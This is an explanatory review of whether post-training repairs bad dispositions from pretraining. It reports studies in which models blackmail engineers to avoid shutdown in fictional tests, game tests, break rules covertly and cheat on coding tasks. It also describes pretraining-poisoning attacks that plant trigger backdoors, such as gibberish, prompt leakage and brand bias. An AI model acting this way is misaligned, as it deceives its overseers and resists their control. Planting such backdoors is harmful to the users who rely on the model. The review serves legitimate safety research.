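# Can post-training repair dispositions damaged during pretraining?

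## What counts as damage, what counts as repair, and three explanations of failure

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Its behavior depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that developers adjust by training the model in stages. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model learns to predict text from a corpus of trillions of tokens and picks up most of its knowledge. Post-training, the last stage, turns the model into an assistant that answers questions and declines dangerous requests.

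Pretraining can leave a model with bad tendencies, for instance if the corpus contains a lot of text in which AI systems deceive people. Developers would much rather fix such a problem in post-training than repeat pretraining, which takes longer. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Allen Institute for AI spent about 47 days on base training for its open 32-billion-parameter model and about nine on post-training. When post-training doesn't fix the problem, there are three competing explanations: the network may have lost some of its ability to learn, the old internal features may survive underneath the new behaviour, or the developers may have used too little repair data or the wrong kind.

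### What each training stage does to the weights

Olmo 3 is a convenient example because its developers published the data for every stage. These are the amounts for the seven-billion-parameter Instruct model, which answers without writing out its reasoning first.

| Stage | What moves the weights | Amount of data |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Next-token loss on general text | 5.9 trillion tokens |
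| Midtraining | Next-token loss on selected text | 100 billion tokens |
| Long-context extension | Next-token loss, with many long documents | 50 billion tokens |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Next-token loss on example answers | 2.15 million prompts |
| Preference optimisation | Pairs of better and worse answers | 259,922 pairs |
| Reinforcement learning | Scores for the model's own answers | 171,950 prompts |

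In pretraining, the model assigns some probability *p* to the token that comes next in the text. The loss is −log *p*, and each update adjusts the weights to make that token slightly more probable. The loss doesn't distinguish good conduct from bad, so the model learns from a story in which an AI lies to its operators the same way it learns from a recipe. Midtraining uses the same loss on different text. The Olmo 3 team chose midtraining text that strengthens code, mathematics and question answering, and already included some instructions and worked reasoning.

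Supervised fine-tuning, the first step of post-training, trains the model by imitation. The loss is still −log *p*, but the text is now a conversation and only the answer's tokens count toward the loss.

Preference optimisation replaces the single example for each prompt with a pair of answers, one preferred and one rejected. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), a widely used method, the loss is −log σ(β[d⁺ − d⁻]). Here d⁺ is the rise in the preferred answer's log-probability since the stage began, d⁻ is the same quantity for the rejected answer, σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model can move from its starting point. The loss falls as d⁺ − d⁻ increases. This signal differs from imitation and can produce different results. When Ettinger and colleagues continued to fine-tune a development model on answers from a stronger one,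 its average benchmark score dropped from 70.3 to 64.5. When they paired the same answers with much weaker ones and ran DPO, the score rose to 72.9.

Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own answers instead of example answers. The model writes several answers to each prompt, a program or a second model scores them, and the update makes the higher-scoring ones more probable. A mathematical answer scores 1 if it equals the reference and 0 otherwise. Code has to pass test cases, and a language model grades open-ended chat between 0 and 1. If every answer in a group gets the same score, the scores provide no training signal, so this stage can only work on behaviour that the model already produces some of the time.

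Post-training uses far less data than the training before it. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports 45 billion post-training tokens for the Olmo 3 family, less than 1% of the roughly 6.1 trillion that came before. Most of these are long reasoning traces. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) lists only 3.4 billion tokens for instruction tuning a sister model on nearly the same set of examples. Only about 5% of Olmo 3's fine-tuning prompts and 10% of its preference pairs come from safety datasets, and its reinforcement-learning prompts have no safety category. Token counts alone don't determine how much influence a stage has, since the order of the data also matters, but they show how little of an ordinary recipe could act as repair.

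### Disposition, damage and repair

A disposition is a model's tendency to act in a certain way across a range of situations. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, gives the examples of refusing dangerous requests, accepting correction or shutdown, and passing up chances to gain access or influence. A single answer is weak evidence of any of these, because a model samples its answers and may respond differently the next time. So researchers measure how often the model misbehaves over many questions and many tries.

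If misbehaviour rises from 0.4% to 0.9% after some training, the difference could be noise. Kaplan recommends first comparing two independent samples from one unchanged model to see how large a difference noise alone can produce. A researcher who finds no change should state how large a change the comparison could have missed. Averages over many traits can also hide a shift. In a preliminary run over seven dimensions of alignment, Kaplan found clear changes in two, while the overall score stayed the same.

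A model is damaged if identifiable earlier training gave it a worse disposition than a matched control, which is a model trained the same way but without the harmful data. Repair is later training that aims to bring the damaged model to the control's level. A badly behaved model is not necessarily damaged, since its control may behave just as badly. Improvement in post-training also doesn't count as successful repair if the model remains worse than its control.

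A researcher therefore needs four rates to claim that a repair failed: the misbehaviour rates of the damaged model (D) and the control (C), each measured before and after identical post-training. The damage is D₀ − C₀ before post-training and D₁ − C₁ after it. The damaged model's rates alone can't show whether the repair worked. For example, post-training might reduce the damaged model's rate from 40% to 15%. If it also reduces the control's rate from 20% to 15%, the repair has worked by this measure, and the remaining 15% is a weakness of the post-training. If it reduces the control's rate from 20% to 3%, 12 percentage points of damage remain.

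The control model must also get the repair data. Otherwise the comparison mixes the effect of the damage with the effect the repair data would have on any model.

In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six branches from one partly pretrained checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights) with a billion parameters. They trained each branch on 500 million tokens of a single kind of text, such as general web pages or safety material, then gave all six the same fine-tuning and the same DPO on general preference data. DPO cut the refusal of harmful requests by 24.0 percentage points in the safety branch and by 32.2 points in the web branch. The ordinary post-training wore refusal down, and the safety text protected the model from some of that loss. Without the web branch as a control, the drop in the safety branch could have been mistaken for damage from its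 last stretch of pretraining.

The two rates from before post-training also help show whether post-training made the repair. To study test-set leakage, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, inserted five copies of benchmark questions into the first 2 billion tokens of a 25-billion-token continued pretraining run, kept a clean version for comparison, and measured both before and after clean post-training. The inflated scores could already be close to normal by the end of the continued pretraining. If Kocyigit and Yildirim had measured only after post-training, they might have credited it with a repair that had already happened during training on plain text. For dispositions, the nearest equivalent is the set of four models that Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, pretrained with different text about AI and then post-trained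 identically.

Research on machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of particular training data, uses a stricter version of the same standard. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that "unlearning" should apply only when the altered model is approximately indistinguishable from one retrained without the data. They point out that a low score on questions about the deleted material proves little by itself, because a retrained model would still get some of those questions partly right, and a model that refuses everything would score zero without resembling the retrained one at all. Repair as defined here requires less, since it concerns a disposition rather than every trace of a dataset. The target is still the control's level, though, and a rate below it may only mean that the model has started refusing harmless requests.

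A good control for a frontier model would require a second expensive pretraining run, so controlled studies tend to use small models or to branch late from a shared checkpoint, as Lu and colleagues did. Branching avoids most of the cost, but it can only reproduce damage that happens after the branch.

### Four tests of repair

A repaired model can match its control on one kind of test but not on another. Four useful tests follow, roughly in order of strictness.

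Under the standard test, the repaired model passes if it misbehaves no more often than its control on the usual safety questions, allowing for statistical noise. Developers ask models similar questions before a release, usually without a control.

The transfer test requires normal behaviour in unfamiliar situations that resemble neither the repair data nor the usual questions. Kaplan cites a 2025 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which a model learned to cheat on coding tasks and became more broadly misaligned. Safety training on chat-style prompts then made it look aligned in chat, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Even a change of settings can count as an unfamiliar situation. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a model that can reason before it answers, on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the model behaved like one trained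 only on correct advice until the harmful share passed three-quarters. With reasoning off, the same weights gave steadily worse answers as the share grew. This experiment involved no repair, but whether a repaired model passes the test could likewise depend on whether reasoning is on, and operators turn it off to save money.

In the cue test, a researcher looks for bad behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular feature, typically one that resembles the harmful training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow training on a narrow set of bad examples. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless chat. The resulting model gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions. When the prompt also told it to format its answer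 as a Python string, as a coding task might, it gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, about ten times as often as without that instruction. GPT-4o without any of this fine-tuning gave no misaligned answers.

The effect is small. Eight questions, each answered a hundred times in each of three training runs, give 2,400 answers, so 0.41% is about ten answers, and two of the questions account for much of that. The damage here also came from fine-tuning, not pretraining. Still, the standard test had not detected it, and a rate of one in 250 would mean thousands of such answers from a system that handles millions of requests.

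The relearning test measures how quickly a repaired model picks up its old bad behaviour again. The researcher briefly trains the repaired model and a control that never had the behaviour, using the same data and number of steps to teach it to both, and compares how fast it appears. The control is needed because almost any model will learn to misbehave if trained to, so only a faster return in the repaired model counts as evidence that the old behaviour left a trace. *Utility-based Perturbed Gradient Descent* (2023) similarly measures how much a network has forgotten by how long it needs to relearn, a practice it takes from Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989). Yoon and colleagues collect cases from the unlearning literature in which a little more fine-tuning, or just storing the weights at lower precision, brought back information that had seemed to be gone.

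Lu and colleagues provide direct evidence that two models can behave alike but respond differently to more training. After supervised fine-tuning, their web and safety branches were within about a point of each other on refusal, instruction following and general capability. A developer who relied on those standard tests would have called the two models interchangeable. The eight-point gap opened only under the DPO that followed. A similar gap appeared when they used reinforcement learning on the harmless task of finding greatest common divisors. The hidden difference was a benefit in this case, and it shrank to almost nothing when the special text made up only a few hundredths of a per cent of prior training.

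How strict the standard for repair should be depends on what will happen to the model. If people use it only through an interface and nobody changes its weights, the relearning test matters less than the cue test. If the weights are public, or the developer plans further training, a quick return of the old behaviour is a practical risk.

### Three explanations, and how to tell them apart

Suppose a damaged model fails one of these tests and its control, after the same post-training, passes.

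The plasticity loss explanation is that the network has become worse at learning in general. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, define plasticity loss as a decline in how much a model can improve on new data with a fixed amount of training. A network that can still learn given unlimited time may therefore have lost plasticity. *Addressing Loss of Plasticity and Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2024) measures plasticity on a single example as one minus the ratio of the loss after an update to the loss before it, with negative values set to zero. The score is 1 if the update brings the loss to zero and 0 if it doesn't reduce the loss at all. On this explanation, repair fails because the network learns anything new, including safe behaviour, less well than it should.

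Entrenched representation is a narrower claim. On this account, the network learns normally and has learned the safe behaviour, but the repair did not remove an internal feature from the harmful training, which can still drive behaviour when something activates it.

One explanation of failure is inadequate repair data. On this account, the network could learn the safe behaviour and lose the bad one, but the developer used too few examples, preferences or rewards, or used ones that didn't cover the situations where the damage appears. A larger or better-chosen set would bring the same model to the control's level.

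Plasticity loss, the failure to gain new knowledge, is easy to confuse with catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old knowledge during new learning. *Why Do Neural Networks Forget* (2026) attributes forgetting largely to conflicting gradients, updates that lower the loss on a new task and raise it on an old one. *Measuring Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* (2017) describes a tradeoff between the two problems. A network needs large weight changes to learn new tasks, but those changes disrupt what it knew before, and holding the weights steady prevents the new learning. The two are also hard to separate in experiments because, as *Utility-based Perturbed Gradient Descent* notes, the networks in most studies of forgetting lose plasticity as well.

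The developer wants repair to make the model forget the bad disposition, but doesn't want a later stage to make it forget the good one. Measuring safe behaviour at several checkpoints helps show whether this later forgetting happened. If it reached the control's level and then fell, the model learned it and forgot it. If it never reached that level, forgetting may not be the problem.

Four interventions help to distinguish the explanations. The table gives the expected result of each intervention, relative to the matched control, if only one explanation is true.

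| The damaged model... | Plasticity loss | Entrenched representation | Inadequate repair data |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) learns an unrelated task | Slower than the control | As fast as the control | As fast as the control |
| (b) gets ten times more repair data | Improves slowly and may level off above the control's rate of misbehaviour | Passes standard tests; misbehaviour behind cues and fast relearning remain | Gap closes if the data were too few, hardly moves if they were the wrong kind |
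| (c) gets better-targeted repair data | Little gain, since the new examples are hard to learn too | Misbehaviour stops where the data reach; fast relearning remains | Gap closes on all four tests |
| (d) trains briefly on the old behaviour | Old behaviour returns no faster than the control learns it, perhaps more slowly | Returns faster than the control learns it | Returns fast after a weak repair, no faster than in the control after an adequate one |

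In row (a), the task has to be unrelated to earlier training, or help from earlier learning will mask a slowdown. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained copies of their models on Vietnamese, a language absent from the main training sequence, and recorded how quickly the loss fell. They then discarded the copies so that the test didn't affect the model under study. In row (b), ten times more data normally also means ten times more updates, so a fair comparison includes a run that repeats the original data for the same number of updates. Row (d) is weak evidence unless the repaired model already behaves like its control at the start, because a model that still misbehaves occasionally has a head start, whatever the cause.

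As Dubiński and colleagues increased the amount of benign chat in the GPT-4o experiment from 100 examples to 10,000, the misbehaviour triggered by the coding cue shrank but did not reach zero. This result fits an entrenched feature and inadequate data equally well, because the repair examples were ordinary chat without the coding format that triggered the misbehaviour. To decide between the two explanations, one would add that format to the repair data, as in (c), and if the misbehaviour then stopped, run the relearning comparison in (d).

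More than one explanation can be true of the same model, and they can reinforce one another. A network with reduced plasticity needs more examples to reach a given level of performance, so an amount of repair data that is enough for the control may be too little for the damaged model. A feature may stay entrenched because the repair data never activate it, so the updates do little to change it. A developer may well find both slow learning in (a) and a fast return in (d). In that case, a method that restores plasticity would still leave the old feature in place.

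## Does damage done before post-training outlast it?

Researchers disagree about whether ordinary post-training already removes most of the damage done in pretraining. If it does, the three explanations have little to explain. Some think a model learns expectations about how an AI behaves from its pretraining text, and that later training weakens these expectations without removing them. Others think post-training determines how a model behaves, so bad text in the pretraining corpus hardly matters by the time anyone uses the model. There is experimental evidence for both views, and two of the main experiments used the same documents.

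### What writing about AI does to a model

The best evidence that this damage persists comes from the four models that Tice and colleagues pretrained. The web has many stories, articles and research papers about AI systems that deceive or overpower people. The team wanted to know whether training on such text makes a model more likely to act that way when a prompt casts it as an AI. Each model has 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 500 billion tokens in pretraining and 50 billion in midtraining.

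The unfiltered model got ordinary web text. For the filtered model, the team used a blocklist to remove writing about AI and hostile non-human minds such as HAL 9000. They removed about 9% of the pretraining text and repeated other documents to make up the length. The remaining two models got the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of all tokens, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. The AI takes the misaligned option in one model's documents and the aligned option in the other's.

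The test has 4,174 questions, each offering a choice between two actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it either follow the developers' specification or be secretly loyal to the model's own values. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios in 2,671 questions. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and had no matching documents. All four models then went through the same post-training, modelled on Olmo 3's. They were fine-tuned on Olmo 3's example conversations, about 150,000 of them on safety, and then trained with DPO.

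The table gives the share of misaligned choices on the questions with matching documents. Before post-training, the prompt told the model that it was an AI.

| Pretraining text | Before post-training | After, prompted as "an AI assistant" | After, prompted as helpful, honest and harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 41% | 34% |
| Filtered | 31% | 31% | 28% |
| Unfiltered, plus misaligned AI | 51% | 27% | 21% |
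| Unfiltered, plus aligned AI | 9% | 12% | 9% |

The largest lasting difference is between the unfiltered model, at 34%, and the model trained on documents about aligned AI, at 9%, both under the most favourable prompt. The gap was about as wide on the textbook questions, 31% against 7%, so the second model hadn't just memorised answers to particular scenarios. But this is evidence that a benefit lasted, and damage might behave differently.

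Damage can be measured by treating ordinary writing about AI as the harmful data and the filtered model as the control. The gap between the models is 14 percentage points before post-training. Afterwards it is 10 points under the similar prompt and 6 under the helpful-honest-harmless one, so part of the damage remained under both prompts. The control is imperfect because the blocklist also removed much of what the model could have learned about AI in general. The team also trained only one model per condition, because each run took about 20,000 hours of computing on an H100 chip. The error bars, mostly one or two points, therefore reflect variation between prompt wordings but not between training runs.

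Post-training also had little effect here. It left the filtered model where it was and made the model with aligned documents slightly worse under the similar prompt. Tice and colleagues think this is because the safety examples mostly taught the model to handle harmful requests from users, while the test covers deception, power-seeking and resistance to shutdown. Olmo 3's seven-billion-parameter model, which can't have seen the synthetic documents because the team used larger Olmo 3 models to write some of them, chose the misaligned action only 14% of the time when prompted as an AI assistant. It had far more pretraining and also went through reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't show what made the difference. But it suggests that a model of this size can do much better than 41% without special documents.

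### The model that got worse text and ended up better

In the third row of the table, the damage did not persist. Before post-training, the model trained on the documents about misaligned AI made misaligned choices 6 points more often than the unfiltered model. After post-training, it made them 13 or 14 points less often, depending on the prompt. On the textbook questions, both models started at 40%, but this model finished at 15% and the unfiltered one at 31%. A developer who tested only the base models would have discarded the one that turned out better.

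Tice and colleagues suggest an explanation from an earlier experiment on toxic language. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained one-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text, adding posts from the forum 4chan to make up between 0 and 25% of the total. They prompted the models with the ToxiGen dataset and scored the toxicity of their responses from 0 to 100. Before post-training, the model trained with 10% 4chan posts scored 49.5 and the model trained only on clean text scored 41.4. After both went through the same fine-tuning and DPO on general preference data, the model trained with 4chan posts was the less toxic of the two, scoring 27.5 against 38.9 for the clean one.

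The proposed mechanism concerns how a network stores concepts. A concept often corresponds to a direction in the space of the network's internal activations, and a network with more concepts than dimensions has to let some directions overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a concept *i* as

E*ᵢ* = max over *j* ≠ *i* of |v*ᵢ* · v*ⱼ*|,

where each v is a direction of length one. A value of 0 means that the concept has a direction to itself, and 1 means that its direction coincides with another concept's or points exactly opposite. With *N* concepts in *M* dimensions, the highest entanglement among them can't fall below √((*N* − *M*)/((*N* − 1)*M*)). For the 12 features and 4 dimensions of a toy network that they built, this comes to 0.43. When one group of features was rare in the toy network's training data, those features were more entangled than the rest, and the difference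 shrank as the group's share of the data grew.

If toxicity is rare in the corpus, its direction in the model's activations overlaps with those of unrelated concepts, so training the model away from toxicity disturbs them too. More toxic text reduces this overlap, and later training can then suppress toxicity with less effect on other concepts. Consistent with this, simple classifiers reading the activations of the one-billion-parameter models detected toxicity slightly but reliably better in the model trained with 25% 4chan data than in the one trained on clean data.

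The size of the benefit depended heavily on the method. Supervised fine-tuning alone left the two models close, with the 10% model at 37.6 and the clean model at 39.3. The largest gains came from steering, which changes activations during generation but doesn't change the weights. At medium strength, it brought the 10% model to 8.2 and the clean model to 28.3. Adding more 4chan text didn't always increase the benefit. After DPO, the model with 20% 4chan scored 29.3, slightly worse than those with 10% or 15%.

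Both experiments show the same reversal, but the explanation fits Tice and colleagues' result only loosely. Their post-training contained few examples of the behaviour in question, so it isn't obvious what would have pushed the model away from its newly distinct concept of misalignment. The model's misalignment rate had also dropped sharply before post-training, in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, although the share of misaligned documents stayed the same. The team has no clear explanation for this drop. When the team added misaligned documents only late in training, the model remained worse than the unfiltered one after post-training. Each condition was run only once, so chance could also account for some of these results. For now, the safest reading is that the damage visible in a base model is a poor predictor of both the size and the direction of the damage left after post-training.

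### The case for post-training

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, tested the documents from Tice and colleagues on a much stronger model. The researchers started with three copies of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. They trained one copy on 230,000 documents about aligned AI, roughly 340 million tokens, and another on the same number of documents about misaligned AI. The third copy skipped this step. All three then went through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions. The researchers left out safety training so that it wouldn't mask or amplify the effect of the documents.

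On the original multiple-choice questions, the model trained on aligned documents did best and the one trained on misaligned documents did worst, as expected. The differences were smaller than among the 6.9-billion-parameter models, and smaller still on the textbook questions. All three models also chose the aligned action much more often than their smaller counterparts had.

The models didn't rank in the same order on other tests. OpenAI ran seven chat evaluations, including one on real ChatGPT conversations chosen because they tend to draw out deception. The two document-trained models scored about the same on five of them. The model trained on aligned documents did better on a sixth, a blackmail scenario, while the one trained on misaligned documents did better on the seventh, which tests concern for human well-being in difficult tradeoffs. On agent tests for covert rule-breaking and for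 cheating on impossible coding tasks, the three models' average scores didn't differ significantly.

This could mean that post-training repaired the damage or that the damage never spread. OpenAI writes that the effects tend to disappear after reasoning training, but also that they fade as the tests move away from the documents' subject matter. If the misaligned documents never made the model worse at, say, honest coding, then reinforcement learning had nothing to repair there. Both models trained on the documents also did at least as well as the untouched model on every chat evaluation. The researchers tentatively suggest that text about alignment failures, however the story ends, makes such failures more salient to the model and helps it learn good behaviour from later rewards. Li and colleagues propose something similar for toxicity. But OpenAI's researchers also warn that the documents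 may have made the models better at noticing a test, which would raise scores without improving behaviour.

The AI Futures Project makes a broader argument for the same side. Critics of its scenario *AI 2027* had worried that stories about rogue AI might bring it about. The group replied, when Claude 4 was a current model, that pretraining is a minority influence on alignment. It argued that Claude mostly behaves like the assistant its developers trained it to be, and hardly at all like a robot from a film. Claude even seems to share its developer's interest in animal welfare, which most internet text lacks. When Claude misbehaves, for example by flattering users, the cause is more often what post-training rewarded. The group also expected reinforcement learning to take up a growing share of training compute, and with it more of the influence on a model's values, though it concedes that it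 has no formal argument linking the two.

The group cites a 2025 experiment by Hu at Anthropic. Fine-tuning a Claude model on invented documents that say Claude habitually games its tests (reward hacking) made the model do so more. Post-training aimed at the model's behaviour then removed most of the effect, while reinforcement learning that only taught an answer format left some of it in place. The model was also trained on the documents in concentrated form after pretraining, which the group considers a more powerful method than scattering them through the corpus.

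One reader objected that all this concerns familiar situations, and that an AI far outside its post-training data may fall back on characters from pretraining. Anthropic later reached a similar conclusion about Claude 4. In fictional tests, models of that family sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid a shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether post-training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, but concluded that the main cause was safety data that consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat. In their account, when the model was working as an agent with tools, it reverted to what it had learned in pretraining about how an AI behaves in a dramatic story.

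Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the AI in a research-sabotage scenario had a name other than Claude, as one would expect if safety training had attached good conduct only to the Claude character. Training the base model on stories about well-behaved AI, without changing the later fine-tuning, reduced the misbehaviour. The claim that science fiction in the pretraining data caused the misbehaviour remains an inference, because there was no Claude pretrained without it for comparison.

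Google DeepMind's results on Gemini point to fine-tuning instead. *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026) compared the finished versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that received only supervised fine-tuning after pretraining. Their scores were very similar on unsafe answers, excessive refusals, cheating on code and several kinds of misaligned choice, so reinforcement learning seems to have added little to these properties in Gemini. A commenter on the post suggested that Google's safety reinforcement learning may be weak, and the post warns against extending the finding to other model families. It also attributes the properties to pretraining and fine-tuning jointly, so the experiment can't show which of the two matters more.

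Google DeepMind's follow-up, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (2026), separates the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning on three undesirable traits. It fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's fine-tuning data and varied only the source of the answers. With answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model was prone to blackmail in a contrived scenario and to doubting that the year was 2026. With Olmo's original answers, both traits largely went away, so pretraining hadn't made them permanent. The third trait, expressing distress when a user keeps insisting that an answer is wrong, hardly depended on the source of the answers. It was also stronger in Gemini than in an Olmo model with the same fine-tuning data, which suggests that pretraining contributed to it.

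Anthropic thus traces blackmail to pretraining and Google DeepMind traces it to fine-tuning, but the two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Claude's safety data included almost nothing about acting as an agent, so its behavior as an agent came from pretraining. Gemini's fine-tuning answers showed a strong tendency to role-play, and the researchers think the blackmail came with that tendency. The blackmail stopped when they replaced the answers to the role-play prompts, about 5% of the total, but deleting those prompts changed almost nothing. Neither company tested whether a model that got a trait from its own pretraining could pass it on by writing the fine-tuning answers for a successor whose pretraining text was clean.

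### Poisoned pretraining data

Anyone can put text on the web, so a separate line of research began with attackers. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tested whether someone who controls a tiny part of the corpus can plant behaviour that survives post-training. They trained models of 600 million to seven billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, and poisoned 0.1% of those tokens by placing imitation chats at random points in the corpus. They then used fine-tuning and DPO to train the models for helpfulness and safety.

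Three of the four attacks left a measurable effect. In the first, a secret trigger phrase made the model produce gibberish, in some models for nearly every prompt. Without the trigger, the model wrote as well as an unpoisoned one. This attack still worked when the poison made up only 0.001% of the corpus. In the second, a trigger made the model repeat the text of its prompt, which could expose private instructions. The third used no trigger and biased the model on particular comparisons, such as those between two brands of printer or between the areas of two American states.

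The failed attack was meant to make models comply with harmful requests whenever the trigger appeared. After post-training, the poisoned models gave no more unsafe answers than clean ones. Of the four behaviours, this was the only one that the safety data directly countered. Ordinary post-training data does not correct a false belief about the size of Texas or show a model how to respond to an unknown trigger. But the result does not establish that post-training repairs whatever it targets, because Zhang and colleagues could not measure most of the attacks properly before post-training, and they suspect that their briefly trained models were too weak to learn this one. The poison did leave some trace, since the models often produced incoherent text when the trigger was present.

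Later work gives some support to the more hopeful reading. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs hardly grows with the size of the model or its corpus, which suggests that attacks are easier than they seemed. But when the researchers fine-tuned a poisoned 6.9-billion-parameter model on simulated alignment data, the attack's success rate fell to nearly zero. By contrast, in a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues, triggers planted by fine-tuning survived safety training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) points out that all the pretraining studies mentioned so far looked at what a chatbot writes and left open whether a planted *action* would survive the longer training of an agent.

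### How far the results conflict

The two experiments that used the same documents differ in several ways at once, and some of the differences matter more than others.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that model size explains much, although small models may be easier to influence. The researchers midtrained models of 12, 27 and about 110 billion parameters on documents about an invented trading world, in which AI clerks assign ships' crews to routes. Some models read about clerks who follow a charter of fair rules, and others about clerks who always pick the cheapest crew. The models then learned the job from 8,192 examples in which both motives lead to the same choice. When the two motives called for different choices, the earlier documents largely determined what the largest model did. The version that had read about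 the charter followed it 90% of the time.

When the team then replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones in which the clerk breaks the charter to save money, the charter model followed the charter 13% of the time. Those few examples outweighed 190 million tokens of midtraining, and the same sensitivity appeared at all three sizes. The setting is artificial and most conditions had a single run, but the effect is too large for either limitation to matter much.

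The amount of synthetic text doesn't explain the conflict very well either. Tice and colleagues used about 5.5 billion tokens of it in each of their main models, roughly sixteen times as much as OpenAI. Yet before post-training, the small models that received a tenth of that amount, late in training, showed a larger effect than those that received all of it. Baines and colleagues found that changing the mix of fine-tuning examples affected behaviour more than large changes in the amount of midtraining. OpenAI added its documents after pretraining, so the closer comparison is with the models from Tice and colleagues that received theirs late. In those models, the damage survived fine-tuning and DPO.

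The kind of post-training probably matters a good deal. Baines and colleagues tried reinforcement learning in place of supervised examples on a 26-billion-parameter model, using tasks on which both motives still earned the same reward. The charter documents raised charter-following by 34 percentage points over a control with supervised examples, but by only 8 points with reinforcement learning and no written reasoning. This agrees with OpenAI's result and suggests that Tice and colleagues' result might not hold under reinforcement learning, which their post-training didn't include. However, when Kutasov and colleagues trained a smaller Claude model on documents about the company's principles and then applied reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness, the benefit of the documents lasted to the end. Those rewards favoured the same conduct as the documents, whereas rewards for solving mathematics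 problems don't depend on that conduct. Further training can also bring out a difference instead of erasing it. The gap in refusals that Lu and colleagues saw open under DPO appeared again when they started from another checkpoint.

Earlier training also affects behavior that the post-training examples don't cover. Even when every example followed the charter, the examples illustrated only five of its seven clauses. On the other two, the largest model complied 53% of the time if midtraining had included text about the charter and 19% if it hadn't. Even at 53%, the model can hardly be said to have learned the rules. Gaps in coverage would also explain why Claude's chat training had no effect on blackmail, and why a false belief about Texas survives safety training.

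The last difference between the studies is how they tested their models, and it explains much of the apparent conflict. On the multiple-choice questions they shared, both teams found that the documents had a lasting effect on the late-trained models in the expected direction. The apparent conflict comes only from realistic chat and agent tasks, which Tice and colleagues didn't attempt because their models couldn't have managed them. A two-option question about a fictional AI closely resembles the documents, so a gap in scores on such questions is weak evidence that a deployed agent would misbehave.

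But testing a model in realistic chat isn't a safe substitute for watching what it does. The two versions of the charter model were nearly indistinguishable in conversation, although one followed the charter 90% of the time and the other 13%. Both could recite the charter, and both claimed to prefer rules to profit at about the same rate. Some of the models trained with reinforcement learning even quoted the charter in their reasoning before picking the cheaper crew. If damage can also go unnoticed in conversation, OpenAI's matching chat scores are less reassuring than its matching scores on agent tasks.

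No study has yet run the experiment that would settle most of this, which would compare matched models with different pretraining, before and after post-training that targets the damaged behaviour. Tice and colleagues measured matched models before and after, but their safety data targeted other behaviours. OpenAI used no safety data. Kutasov and colleagues targeted the relevant behaviour but had no control with different pretraining. Zhang and colleagues came closest with the attack on safety training. Their repair data opposed the planted behaviour, and the poisoned models ended up no less safe than clean ones. But they had no reliable measurement from before post-training, so we don't know how much damage there was to repair.

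## Explanation one: the network has lost the ability to learn

Tice and colleagues' models, which had different pretraining, still behaved differently after identical post-training. Such results could arise because earlier training left some networks worse at learning anything new. The best evidence that training can have this effect comes from image classifiers and simulated robots, because researchers can train those networks thousands of times. The effect can be severe in those networks, but mostly under conditions harsher than a language model's post-training.

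### Two thousand tasks in a row

In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained one network on thousands of tasks in sequence. Each task was to tell apart two kinds of object, such as cats and houses, in images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The network had three convolutional layers, which detect local patterns in an image, and three fully connected ones. For each task, it made 250 passes over 1,200 training images and then classified 200 new ones. The tasks didn't get harder over time, so falling accuracy would mean the network was learning less from each.

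On the early tasks, the network classified up to 88% of the new images correctly. By the 2,000th task, it did little better than a linear network, which has no hidden layers, and with some settings it did worse. Dohare (2023), in *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, an earlier version of the work, puts the fall at 89% to 77%. The decline appeared at every step size the team reported. (The step size, or learning rate, controls how far each update moves the weights.)

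In a second experiment, the team trained an 18-layer residual network, a common design with shortcuts between layers, on five classes of image, then added five more at a time until there were 100. The old classes stayed in the training data, so forgetting couldn't explain a drop in accuracy. At each stage, they compared the network with one trained from scratch on the same classes. The earlier training helped at first but began to hurt after 40 classes. By the end, the network was 5% less accurate than the one trained from scratch.

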